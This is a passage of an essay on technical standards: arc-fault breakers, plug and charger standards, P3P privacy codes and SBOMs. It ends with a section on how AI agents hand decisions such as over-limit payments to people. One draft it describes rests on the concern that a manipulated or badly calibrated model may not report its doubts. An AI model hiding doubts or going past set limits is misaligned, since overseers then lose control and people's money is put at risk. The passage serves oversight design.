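Engineers first considered making ordinary breakers trip at lower currents. NEMA's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters Using Advanced Technology to Reduce Electrical Fires* explains that this would have cut the power too often, because many appliances draw a brief surge when they start. The new devices instead use electronics to recognise the electrical pattern of an arc, but some motors and dimmer switches produce similar patterns.

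The code panel considered requiring arc-fault circuit interrupters throughout the home but began with bedroom circuits. The requirement appeared in the 1999 edition and took effect in January 2002. UL had started work on a standard for the devices only in 1998 and published it the following February, according to ANSI's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter Standard*. The panel therefore had far less experience with them than it had had with ground-fault interrupters. *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (Dini, 2001) reports that UL told the panel the devices would not detect every arcing fault. Later editions nevertheless extended the requirement to much of the home.

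Cost was one objection. According to the City of Fairfax in Virginia, early devices cost $75 to $160 each, compared with $10 to $20 for an ordinary breaker. The price later fell to between $40 and $50, which reduced the extra cost per circuit from at least $55 to between $20 and $40. Installing them on a dozen circuits would still add $240 to $480 to the cost of a house.

False trips were another objection. *Electrical Fires and Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection*, from the insurer-funded research institute IBHS, reports that opponents in several states used both arguments when they tried to remove or weaken the requirement. Some trips that annoy householders are correct, because the electrician has let two wires touch that should be separate. *Electrical Contractor* suggests temporarily fitting a ground-fault breaker to check for this fault. Manufacturers have improved their designs,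 but a householder who loses patience can go back to an ordinary breaker, which has no arc protection. The owner of an AI agent could likewise turn off its permission requests if it asks too often.

The benefit is harder to measure than the cost. A 1987 study found that wiring fires happened mostly in homes more than 20 years old, with the highest rates in those over 40. CPSC staff therefore saw the greatest potential for arc-fault interrupters in older homes, which a code for new installations hardly affects. A device that a builder installed in a new home in 2002 may provide most of its benefit after 2022, if its electronics still work.

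The main participants in the dispute also had money at stake. NAHB (2017), which represents home builders, stressed that the devices can limit the effects of an arc but can't prevent one. *For Safety's Sake*, from Eaton, which sells the devices, accused some in the industry of trying to hold back safety. The figure of 40,000 fires indicates the size of the problem but not how many fires the devices would prevent. On this evidence, the case for requiring arc-fault interrupters is much weaker than the case for ground-fault interrupters.

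### What each rule fixed

| Rule | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 wire table | Wire size for a given current | Very little |
| Code on ground faults | Which outlets need protection | Whether the device sits in the breaker or the outlet |
| UL 943, for ground-fault devices | How the device must perform | Much of its internal design |
| Code on arc faults | Which circuits need protection and, in practice, where the device goes | How it detects an arc |
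| UL 1699, for arc-fault devices | Performance tests and some construction details | How it detects an arc |

The 1897 wire table was close to a mechanism standard. The later code rules specify installation practice. UL's standards mostly specify what a device must do in a test, so they resemble outcome standards, but the outcome is a laboratory result rather than fewer deaths.

This division let each part change separately. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) reports that UL tightened its ground-fault standard in 2003 and 2006 to make the devices more reliable. The list of rooms in the code could stay the same. Manufacturers of arc-fault breakers use different detection methods, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Circuit Breaker Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters (AFCI)*.

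The code was less flexible about where the arc-fault device could be installed. Manufacturers had patented versions that fitted into a wall outlet, but the code's restrictions left almost no market for them, according to ASHI's *AFCIs Come of Age*. The 2011 edition created a market by requiring, from January 2014, arc protection when someone replaced an outlet in a covered room. This also began to bring protection to older homes.

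### Slow adoption and interested voters

All 50 states enforce the code, according to NFPA's *National Electrical Code* page, but they enforce different editions. Wisconsin moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition on 1 September 2026 (Morris, 2026, *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*). Nineteen states were then using the 2023 edition and six the 2026 edition. Kansas has no statewide code, and a list from Mike Holt Enterprises shows Indiana using the 2008 edition for commercial buildings. States can catch up quickly. Oklahoma adopted the 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions in three successive Septembers from 2021 (State of Oklahoma, *National Electrical Code Adoptions*).

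Delaying a new rule leaves people without useful protections, but it also gives states time to find out whether the rule works. A state that waited before requiring arc-fault interrupters got cheaper and probably better devices.

The code's panels and NFPA's membership include people who profit from their decisions. In 1980 a panel approved plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and sent the proposal to NFPA's annual meeting. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against it. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

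The concern about toxic fumes from burning plastic had some scientific basis, and a jury found that the steel group had broken none of NFPA's rules. The jury still held the country's largest producer of steel conduit liable for unreasonably restraining trade and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law tripled. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel conduit producer had no immunity from antitrust law. The code's regular revision had partly corrected NFPA's decision four years earlier, when the 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys.

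A three-year cycle suits house wiring because outlets, cables and the human heart change little in that time, but AI agents gain new abilities within months. A rule that named a particular agent technology might be obsolete before the next edition, and Wisconsin would have kept it for nine years. A rule about which actions need a safeguard would probably last longer, especially if a separate standard for the safeguard could change more often.

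## Mains plugs and phone chargers

Ground-fault outlets spread through American homes partly because old appliances still plugged into them. Changing the shape of the plug is much harder, since a new plug is useless without a matching socket. Britain managed it in the 1940s. An international committee designed a universal plug in 1986, but almost no country uses it. The European Union tried voluntary agreements on a common phone charger for years before it passed a law in 2022.

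### The British plug

Before the Second World War, British homes had round-pin sockets for 2, 5 or 15 amperes, and each socket usually had its own fuse. In June 1942 a government committee began planning the wiring of houses to be built after the war. It met 22 times before reporting in January 1944 (IEE Wiring Matters, *The Origin of the BS 1363 Plug and Socket-Outlet System*, 2006).

The committee proposed running one loop of cable, called a ring circuit, past all the sockets. Because a household rarely uses every socket at full power, one 30-ampere fuse could serve 15 of them. The old system needed at least nine fuses for a three-bedroom house. According to a 1957 government pamphlet, the ring circuit saved 30 per cent of the cable and about 25 per cent of the wiring cost.

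The ring circuit's 30-ampere fuse lets through far more current than the thin cord of a lamp can carry, so a faulty cord could overheat without blowing the fuse. The committee therefore put a smaller fuse in every plug. It also wanted shutters over the live holes to protect children. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Technical improvements* describes how the shutters work in the final design. The earth pin is 5 mm longer than the other two, so it makes contact first and pushes the shutters aside for them.

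Most members at first preferred a 10-ampere plug with round pins, but all eventually agreed on 13 amperes, enough for a 3-kilowatt heater (13 × 230 = 2,990 watts). They argued in their report that a single standard was worth more than individual preferences or minor technical advantages. In December 1946 the Minister of Supply told Parliament that manufacturers still needed about 12 months to re-tool (Hansard, 1946). The standard, BS 1363, appeared in 1947.

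The standard came decades after British homes began using electricity. But the war had halted housebuilding, and many of the sockets that postwar Britain would need did not exist yet. The committee saw early that it could set a standard before they were installed, and it did so.

The design also tied the plug to the wiring behind the wall. On a ring circuit, an appliance with an unfused plug would have no proper protection for its cord, so Britain can't easily adopt another country's plug. Smaller changes are easier. The standards body BSI revised the whole of BS 1363 in 2023, partly to cover sockets and adaptors with built-in USB chargers (BSI, *Get plugged in to the changes to the BS 1363 standard series*), but kept the pins in the same positions.

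It is unclear how many lives the design has saved. The article in IEE Wiring Matters calls the system unequalled for safety but gives no accident figures, and its author worked for the plug manufacturer MK Electric.

### A universal plug

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, wanted all countries with a supply of about 250 volts to use the same plug. Its design, IEC 60906-1, is smaller than the British plug, carries 16 amperes and requires shutters in the socket. The IEC (1986) recommended that any country that needed a new system adopt it as the only national standard.

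Few countries needed a new system. South Africa adopted the design unchanged and made it the preferred standard in 2013, with a phase-in period of more than 20 years. Paraguay adopted it in 2022, at first as a voluntary standard. Brazil altered it, using two pin sizes and dropping the requirement for shutters. Elsewhere, other sockets were already installed. *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that the Second World War interrupted early work on a common plug, and that most countries had built up their own systems by the time talks resumed in the 1950s.

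National rivalry made agreement harder. Bjorn Folcker, who chaired the IEC's committee, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Plugging Into New Electrical Standard Is Tough* (1994), "Everyone was in favor of the universal system, provided it was their own." By then CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, had drawn up a rival design, although it had once estimated that converting its 18 member countries would cost $125 billion. A British politician complained that this plug looked suspiciously French and German, but German plug makers opposed it too, and CENELEC gave up in 1995.

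The idea came up again when an Italian who had moved to Britain wrote to the European Commission to suggest that the whole EU adopt IEC 60906-1. An advisory group, the REFIT Platform, replied in its *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017). It estimated that old and new sockets would have to coexist for more than 75 years, at a cost of 100 billion euros, or about 200 euros per EU resident, and that the change would produce some 700,000 tons of electrical waste.

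The group considered all the existing national systems safe, so it saw no evident gain in safety to offset this. Using adaptors for years would even add some risk. The group was more worried about badly made products. About 1,000 of the 18,909 warnings that EU countries had issued about dangerous products in ten years concerned plugs and adaptors, so it recommended spending money on inspections instead.

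Other designers had more success with plugs that fit existing wall sockets. The Europlug, a small two-pin plug for low-power appliances, works in most of continental Europe. A larger plug, CEE 7/7, fits both German and French sockets. Each works in more than 100 countries.

The universal plug could have had a similar transition, with sockets that accept both old and new plugs. Manufacturers could make such sockets because the universal plug's two main pins are the same distance apart as those of most European plugs. The standard discourages them on the ground that they are likely to be unsafe with some foreign plugs. That may be sound safety advice, but it also discourages the approach that eased the ARPANET's move to TCP/IP, when many host computers ran both the old and new protocols for a while.

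### The micro-USB agreement

Phones are easier to change than houses, because people replace them every few years. In 2009 manufacturers sold phones with about 30 kinds of charger. That March the European Commission told them to agree on a common charger or face a law, according to EUbusiness' *A common European mobile phone charger* (2011). They signed a voluntary agreement in June and chose micro-USB, a small connector that many phones already had.

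The agreement fixed the connector on the charger but allowed a phone to have any socket as long as its manufacturer made an adaptor available. The European Commission's *Briefing Note* (2012), written for a meeting with Apple, states that negotiators included this clause "in particular in order to accommodate Apple". It also reports that 95 per cent of the signatories' new models in early 2012 offered common charging.

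That figure overstates the agreement's success, because a phone counted as compliant if its owner could buy an adaptor. Apple still complied when it introduced its Lightning connector in September 2012, although customers had to pay about 20 euros for the adaptor. When people complained, the Commission replied that it could not interfere with a company's prices.

Still, the number of charging systems fell from 30 to three. The agreement expired in 2014, the year an industry group published USB-C, a connector that carries more power than micro-USB and fits either way up. Manufacturers proposed a new agreement in 2018, but the European Commission found it unsatisfactory because it covered only smartphones and still allowed proprietary sockets. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), about 39 per cent of mobile phones still used micro-USB by then, and about 20 per cent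 of smartphones had a proprietary connector.

Competition Policy International (2022) suggests that the last holdout may have had fundamentally different incentives from the other firms. One possible reason, given in the Commission's assessment, is that accessories for proprietary connectors cost more and a customer who owns several is less likely to switch brands. Another round of talks would not have changed those incentives.

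### If micro-USB had become law

Apple later used the events of 2009 to argue against regulation. In a statement that Engadget's *Apple says EU push for universal phone charger would 'stifle innovation'* reprints in full, it said a micro-USB mandate would have held back both Lightning and USB-C. That would have depended on how legislators wrote the mandate.

| What a 2009 law might have fixed | Lightning in 2012 | USB-C on phones in 2015 |
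|---|---|---|
| Connector on the charger, adaptors allowed | Legal with an adaptor | Legal with an adaptor |
| Socket on the phone, changeable only by a new law | Illegal as the only socket | Illegal as the only socket until about late 2017 |
| Socket on the phone, changeable by the Commission | Illegal unless the Commission allowed it | Probably a shorter delay |

The date in the second row is an estimate based on the later USB-C law, which applied three years and three months after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission had proposed a change as soon as USB-C appeared in 2014, phone makers could have dropped micro-USB in late 2017, more than two years after the first USB-C phones went on sale. Disagreement over the change could have made the wait much longer.

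A strict micro-USB law for phones would probably not have prevented the invention of USB-C, because its designers also wanted it for laptops and other devices. The law also would not have affected the many cheap phones that kept micro-USB until 2021 anyway. But it would have kept a better connector off new phones for some time, so it would have been premature by the earlier test.

Waiting was a good choice here partly because it did little harm. Fifteen years of incompatible chargers left people with extra cables, but a similar delay in dealing with a fire hazard could have killed people. The EU wanted to make charging more convenient and reduce electronic waste, and its impact assessment left the safety of chargers to other laws. The phone case is therefore evidence about innovation much more than about safety.

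### What the 2022 directive fixes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) has applied to phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and eight other kinds of device since 28 December 2024, and to laptops since 28 April 2026. Any of these devices that can charge by cable must have a USB-C socket that works at all times. Those that can charge at more than 5 volts, 3 amperes or 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery, a protocol in which the device and charger agree on a voltage and current.

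A USB-C charger starts at 5 volts, which any USB device can accept. It then lists the voltages it can supply and the maximum current at each. The device requests one of them, and the charger accepts, changes its voltage and sends a message when the power is ready. A phone might request 9 volts at 3 amperes (27 watts), and a laptop 20 volts at 5 amperes (100 watts). If either side doesn't support the protocol, the charger stays at 5 volts. As in TLS, the two ends negotiate, so old and new equipment can work together, and a laptop charger won't send 20 volts to a phone that can't take it.

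Manufacturers can still design their own batteries and charging circuits. They can add their own fast-charging protocols if Power Delivery still works fully. They can also sell a device that charges only wirelessly, with no socket. The directive describes rules for wireless charging as "premature", but it required the Commission to ask standards bodies to start drafting them by the end of 2024.

The directive also doesn't specify the connector on the charger's end of the cable. The Commission considered specifying one but decided against it, because doing so could have made the charging points in airports, trains and cars obsolete. Other EU rules cover the charger itself.

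The EU put the technical details in an annex so that the Commission can keep them up to date by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The Commission must first consult experts from the member countries. Its change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. The Commission must also report every five years on whether to add more kinds of device, a longer cycle than the US electrical code's three years.

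### Apple's objection and the evidence so far

Apple argued in January 2020 that forcing every smartphone to use the same connector "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it". It also warned of waste, since customers owned more than a billion devices with Lightning sockets. When the Commission proposed the law in September 2021, its officials replied that they could revise it if industry developed a better wired technology. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, told reporters that the industry had had "plenty of time to come up with their own solutions" (Fortune, 2021).

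Copenhagen Economics' *United in diversity* (2021) estimated that consumers would lose 1.5 billion euros over seven years if a mandate blocked or delayed new connectors. Apple commissioned the study behind this figure, according to Engadget. Even if the estimate is right, the loss is roughly 50 cents a year for each EU resident, which many people might be willing to pay to carry one fewer cable.

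The Commission has already used its power to update the rules. The directive originally cited the 2021 edition of the Power Delivery standard, but *Common Charger Directive (CCD)*, the current guide from the Irish regulator ComReg, cites the 2022 edition. Guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) referred to an amended annex in May 2024, seven months before the rules applied to any phone. This is encouraging, though adopting a new edition of the same protocol is much easier than replacing the socket.

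USB-C itself has also improved without changing shape. While the directive was in preparation, the industry raised the connector's maximum power from 100 to 240 watts.

Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, 15 months before it had to. The law probably hastened that decision, but it wasn't responsible for the whole industry's move. A study for the Commission had found that convergence on USB-C was "expected to occur anyway", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission impact assessment study suggests making USB-C connectors mandatory*. By then, Lightning was the main exception among smartphones.

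Two years is too short to test Apple's main claim, since seven years passed between micro-USB and USB-C. If the law discourages someone from designing a successor, that effect will be hard to observe because the product will never appear. The directive also makes it harder for a successor to gain market acceptance, which the Commission must consider before it changes the required connector. A phone sold in the EU can't have a new wired connector as its only socket. A manufacturer could put the new socket beside a USB-C one, which takes up space in a thin phone, or try it first in other countries or in a product the directive doesn't cover.

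## Machine-readable disclosures in software: P3P and SBOMs

A phone can measure whether a charger supplies the voltage it listed, but it is much harder to check a website's promises about personal data or a software company's list of the parts in its program. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published in 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in codes that browsers could act on. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components in a standard format so that others can look for known flaws in them. These formats are the closest precedents for AI agents' audit artifacts, because the party under scrutiny usually writes the record. Programs could read both formats, but the contents were often wrong.

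### P3P's compact policies

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, tested P3P before approving it. In December 2000, it set conditions for approval, including working software tools and at least ten live websites using the format (W3C, 2000). It announced the finished standard in April 2002 as a cross-industry agreement (W3C, 2002).

A website using P3P published a full privacy policy in XML, a structured text format. It could also send a compact policy with each cookie, the small piece of data that lets a site recognise a returning browser. The compact policy summarised the full one in codes of three or four characters. This was a common one in 2010:

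NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM

| Codes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOI | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| ADM, DEV, PSAi | It uses data for administration and research and, if the visitor opts in, for analysis under an ID code |
| COM, NAV, DEM | The data cover the visitor's computer, the pages visited, and traits such as age or income |
| OUR, OTRo | Companies that help fulfil requests receive data, as do other companies accountable to the site unless the visitor opts out |
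| STP, IND | The site keeps data only as long as the purpose requires, and may keep data indefinitely |

Internet Explorer, by far the most popular browser in 2002, used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. Its default setting was strictest with third-party cookies, such as those from an advertiser whose banner appears on someone else's page. It rejected any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy, or whose policy contained a combination of codes meaning that the site collected identifying data without offering a choice. It deleted a site's own cookies at the end of the visit if they came with such a policy. It accepted everything else, including cookies with the policy above.

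The browser didn't check whether the codes were valid or whether any were missing, so it treated a site that sent invalid codes better than one that sent none. Facebook's entire compact policy in 2009 was the invalid code HONK, and Amazon's in 2010 was AMZN.

People found this loophole before P3P was finished, because Microsoft had already released the filter in 2001. In January 2002, a lawyer proposed sending codes that would satisfy the browser, plus an extra code that it would ignore. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who had helped oversee P3P's design (IAPP, *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, 2010), replied on a W3C mailing list that the extra code basically meant "just kidding" and that the proposal clearly violated the specification (Cranor, 2002).

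### What the websites declared

Eight years later, *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Most came from a search engine's list of sites known to have such policies. The rest came from popular sites, advertisers and sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals. A program checked each policy for invalid codes, missing required codes and codes that contradicted each other. It found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34 per cent. The share falls to 24 per cent if each domain counts once, because a few hosting companies had repeated the same faulty policy on thousands of sites.

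Some administrators made honest mistakes, such as swapping letters or using a code that had appeared only in early drafts of P3P. Others had copied bad advice. Microsoft's support pages recommended the policy CAO PSA OUR to get around a problem with cookies in page frames. That policy is invalid because it leaves out what data the site collects and how long it keeps them. It accounted for 2,756 of the faulty policies, about a quarter.

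Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get their cookies past Internet Explorer and gave little thought to accuracy. They inferred this from the codes without interviewing anyone, but administrators certainly had that incentive. Internet Explorer would have accepted nearly 98 per cent of the faulty policies. It would have objected to only 381 policies in the whole sample, and 118 of those had no detectable errors. A site could therefore lose its cookies for describing its practices correctly, even though Internet Explorer accepted HONK.

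A stricter format check would have missed the 11-code policy shown earlier, which contains none of the errors the program looked for. A blogger recommended it in 2002 as one that would pass any privacy setting, and it appeared on 4,360 of the sites. When the researchers examined 30 of those sites by hand, they could find no ordinary privacy policy on half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the codes, so the 34 per cent is a minimum.

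Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies, 134 had errors in those policies, which suggests that TRUSTe wasn't checking the codes.

Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission probably had the power to punish companies for false policies, but by 2010 it had not brought a case.

W3C stopped work on P3P 1.1 in 2006 because too few browser makers intended to support it. Microsoft later dropped P3P from Windows 10, which removed the main reason for websites to send the codes. W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists both versions as retired. The idea persisted, though, and Cranor (2013) remarked in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* that newer proposals for privacy symbols and set-once controls were reminiscent of conversations in the 1990s.

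### Ingredient lists for software

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components often contain further components. In December 2021, engineers had to find out which of their systems contained Log4j, a widely used logging library with a dangerous flaw called Log4Shell. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) notes that a patch was available after 16 days. Finding and updating every affected system was much harder, and a US government review board thought the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer".

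An SBOM should make that search quick. Two widely used formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation began in 2010, and CycloneDX, which the software security group OWASP introduced in 2018. Both give each component a name, a version and usually an identifier. For example, pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 means version 2.5.3 of facenet-pytorch from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. A scanner can look up each identifier in a database of known flaws and report the matches.

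SBOM formats require very little. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, the name of the format and its version. A CycloneDX file can therefore be valid even if it lists no components.

A US executive order of May 2021 promoted SBOMs for software sold to the federal government. Later that year, a Commerce Department agency published seven minimum elements for an SBOM: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the list and the time it was written. TechTarget reports that small groups within the US Army then began trying out SBOM requests in supplier contracts.

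In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its government-wide rules on software suppliers' security practices and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Later that year the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner organisations replaced the 2021 list of SBOM elements. They added ten elements, including the SBOM author's digital signature, the tool that made the SBOM, and whether it was made before or after the software was built. They also replaced "supplier name" with "component producer", because "supplier" could mean a distributor. The document states that it creates no new requirements, so a buyer still has to ask for an SBOM.

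The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to create, maintain and retain an SBOM, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security group. Full enforcement begins in December 2027, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The SBOM belongs in the technical documentation that authorities can inspect, but manufacturers don't have to publish it. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components a program uses directly. A manufacturer could meet that minimum without listing Log4j if the program used it only through another library.

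### Same software, different lists

Hardly anyone writes an SBOM by hand. Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions a year later. Every tool filled in the formats' mandatory fields every time. The researchers then scored each pair of tools by dividing the number of components that both listed by the length of the longer list. If one tool listed 100 components and the other 60, with 10 in common, the score would be 10 per cent.

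Actual agreement was about that low, averaging 7.8 per cent for C and C++ projects, 12.8 per cent for Java and 10.1 per cent for Python in 2024. A year later it was slightly lower for all three. Even different versions of the same tool agreed on only about half the components.

Some of the disagreement was about how the tools labelled components. For one pair of tools, agreement on C and C++ projects rose from 2.7 to 76 per cent when the researchers matched components by name alone. For most pairs, this changed agreement by only a few percentage points. The researchers also built a hand-checked list of 660 components in 100 Python projects. The best tool found 58.5 per cent of them in the 36 projects it could analyse, and no other tool found more than 43 per cent.

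In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lock files, in which the software that downloads components records the exact version of each one.

| Tool | JavaScript components found | Rust components found | Result without a lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
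| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Tries to install JavaScript projects; finds 3.2% for Rust |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty list |

Syft and Trivy scored badly on JavaScript mainly because they left out components that developers use only to build or test a program. This is reasonable for a list of what customers receive, but attackers have also targeted development tools. Syft was also inconsistent, leaving these components out for one package manager and including them for two others. When a project had no lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list without a warning. None of the three tools filled in the supplier's name, one of the seven American minimum elements.

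Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, got much better results. They started from 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and gave Syft and Trivy a lock file wherever they could find or create one. The two tools produced identical lists that matched the lock files perfectly. Prado and colleagues found that Trivy missed about 16 per cent of Rust components, but they used a newer version of Trivy and different projects, which may explain the difference.

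The perfect score shows that both tools can copy a lock file correctly, but it doesn't account for components that the lock file omits. The researchers' automatic method for creating lock files worked for 96 per cent of the Rust projects that lacked one, but only 19 per cent of the Python projects.

A correct list also doesn't guarantee useful warnings. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 security alerts for 16 projects by hand and could confirm only nine. In most of the others, the program contained the flawed component but never ran the component's flawed code.

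### Two valid lists for one program

Suppose a company writes an online shop in JavaScript and makes two SBOMs for it, one with Trivy and one with Syft. The shop is invented, but Prado and colleagues found each of these differences in real projects.

| Component | Trivy's list | Syft's list |
|---|---|---|
| express, which runs the web server | Listed | Listed |
| escodegen 1.8.1, used only for testing | Missing | Listed |
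| source-map 0.2.0, used only by escodegen | Listed as if the shop used it directly | Listed |
| @hot-loader/react-dom 17.0.2, installed under the name react-dom | Listed as react-dom | Listed as @hot-loader/react-dom |
| jQuery 3.2.1, copied into a folder by hand | Missing | Missing |

Both files are valid CycloneDX, and every component in them has a name, a version and an identifier, but only Syft's file lists escodegen 1.8.1. If attackers added password-stealing code to that version, an incident responder searching Trivy's file would find nothing and move on to the next product, while the company's test machines kept leaking passwords.

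The fourth component, a modified copy of the popular library react-dom, can cause problems with either list. If someone discovers a flaw in the modifications, a search for @hot-loader/react-dom will find the component only in Syft's list. If the flaw is in the original code, the copy has probably inherited it, but the warning will name react-dom, which appears only in Trivy's list.

Neither list would include the jQuery file, even though that version of jQuery has known flaws. The third tool, cdxgen, can sometimes find such copies from their file names, and it marks the result as a low-confidence guess.

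A responder who had both lists would notice the differences but still need to know what each tool had left out. Reichmann and colleagues tested five tools in six programming languages and found that the tools missed almost all components added while a program is built or running. The organisations that define SBOMs also disagree about what belongs in one. As Reichmann and colleagues read the definitions, code that a program loads while running counts as a component for Germany's cybersecurity agency but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

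### Timing, layer or enforcement?

Bad timing explains little of P3P's failure. It wasn't premature by the test described earlier, because it didn't keep a better design from being used and websites could drop it very easily. It may have come too late, since advertisers were already tracking people with cookies before 2002, but releasing it sooner wouldn't have given websites any more reason to be truthful.

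Checking at the browser layer was a more serious problem, because a browser can read a site's codes but can't see what the company does with the data on its own servers. Leon and colleagues thought that checking for invalid codes would have reduced those errors over time, and Microsoft should have done it. But they warned that other errors might then increase, and 4,360 sites were already using a policy that passed every format check. Only someone with access to the company, or the power to punish it, could have made the declarations reliable.

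P3P therefore failed mainly because of poor enforcement, and a browser that rewarded any declaration made the problem worse. DMARC reports give the owner of an email domain some evidence from other people's servers, but P3P had no such outside source.

SBOMs have a different problem. Most of the errors in these studies came from tools meant to produce a correct list, but the standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, specify how to describe a component without settling which components a list should include. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (February 2024) had already found this confusion. An interface standard needs to define what its fields mean as well as their format, and these two don't fully do so.

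Enforcement alone wouldn't fix this, because an inspector can't fault a company for leaving out its test tools until somebody decides whether they must be included. Timing matters here because if the European duty takes effect before there is a clear definition, thousands of manufacturers may build their procedures around whatever their current tool lists, and a later definition will be harder to introduce. CISA revised its guidance on coverage in 2026, but that guidance isn't binding.

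SBOMs have one advantage over P3P in that outsiders can check much of their content. An inspector with the source code can build the program and compare the result with the SBOM. The new signature field doesn't replace this check, because a signature shows only who wrote the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since. The author may still have left something out, and the same is true of a signed log from an AI agent.

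### What a shared format made possible

Supporters of SBOMs can reply that a poor shared format is much better than none. Wang and colleagues could compare more than 50,000 lists automatically because the tools used common formats. If each company had described its components in its own way, nobody would have known how badly the lists disagreed. In November 2024, CISA and Carnegie Mellon University started a project to study the differences (Livesay, 2024, *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes*). Prado and colleagues plan to turn the errors they found into a standard test for tools.

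Other developers can also build on an imperfect list. *sbom-unifier* (2026) describes software that combines the output of several tools to fill in missing fields. Individual tools have improved too. Zhou and colleagues used versions of Syft and Trivy that produced empty lists from the main type of JavaScript lock file. Prado and colleagues used slightly newer versions, which produced partial lists. None of these improvements required a change to SPDX or CycloneDX.

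This is a good argument for fixing a format early, but improvement doesn't follow automatically. Average agreement between tools did not rise in the year that Wang and colleagues measured. P3P's errors were also easy to count. Researchers found technical errors in about a third of the full policies they examined in 2003, and a later study of 14,720 full policies found syntax errors in 73 per cent. Websites had little reason to correct these errors, because Internet Explorer looked only at the compact policies and accepted almost all of those. A company that buys software has more leverage because it can run a second tool on the product and refuse to pay until the supplier explains the differences.

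## How agents escalate decisions to people

An escalation message, like a P3P policy, can be valid and still fail, because the right person may receive a well-formed question and answer it carelessly. Engineers also haven't agreed on the form of the question. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research and specifications available by the end of August 2026 and called escalation from agents to people a pattern, "not a settled protocol". Several designs cover parts of escalation, but they differ in how much they fix and at which layer.

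### A payment over the limit

The travel agent described earlier has a spending limit of 900 euros and a bill for 930, and the airline will release the seat in twenty minutes. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out step by step what could happen next. Sato, of the company MyAuberge, published it as an Internet-Draft, so it is not a standard.

HEM leaves the decision to stop mainly to the software around the model. It checks each action against written rules, which can allow the action, forbid it or send it to a person. The traveller's rule would send a person any purchase that takes the total above 900 euros. The agent can also ask for help on its own initiative. But for five of the ten triggers, including evidence of illegal activity and an exhausted budget, Sato forbids the software to rely on the agent to report doubts, because a badly calibrated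 or manipulated model may not do so.

The software then blocks every change to the booking. The agent can still plan and read the booking, but any attempt to pay returns an error. The software sends the question to the first person on an ordered list, in this case the traveller. The question includes an identifier, the payment the agent wants to make, the reason for stopping, the state of the booking and the time allowed for an answer.

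The traveller can approve, approve with conditions, order a different action, ask for more time or end the session. The traveller can also give the agent more resources, but only when its budget is running out. HEM allows a plain refusal only for certain kinds of question, such as a request to confirm an irreversible action. Approval doesn't override the owner's rules. The software checks them again, and the payment still fails if another rule bars all non-refundable fares.

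Suppose the traveller has eight minutes to answer and a partner is next on the list. The traveller can ask once for up to eight more minutes. Using all of them would leave the partner only four minutes before the airline releases the seat. HEM's request includes a time limit for each person but has no general field for a deadline set by someone else, such as the airline. If nobody answers, the software suspends the booking or ends the session, whichever the owner chose in advance. Sato forbids automatic approval when a rule has sent the payment to a person.

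Resuming the purchase can cause the double charge described earlier. If the connection to the payment service drops after the traveller approves, the agent doesn't know whether it has paid. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) would require the agent to find out before trying again. Under the draft, if people change their minds, the system keeps every reply, and a correction points to the reply it replaces. If the payment is already under way, a correction that would change it counts as a new instruction and needs its own authorisation.

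### What each design fixes

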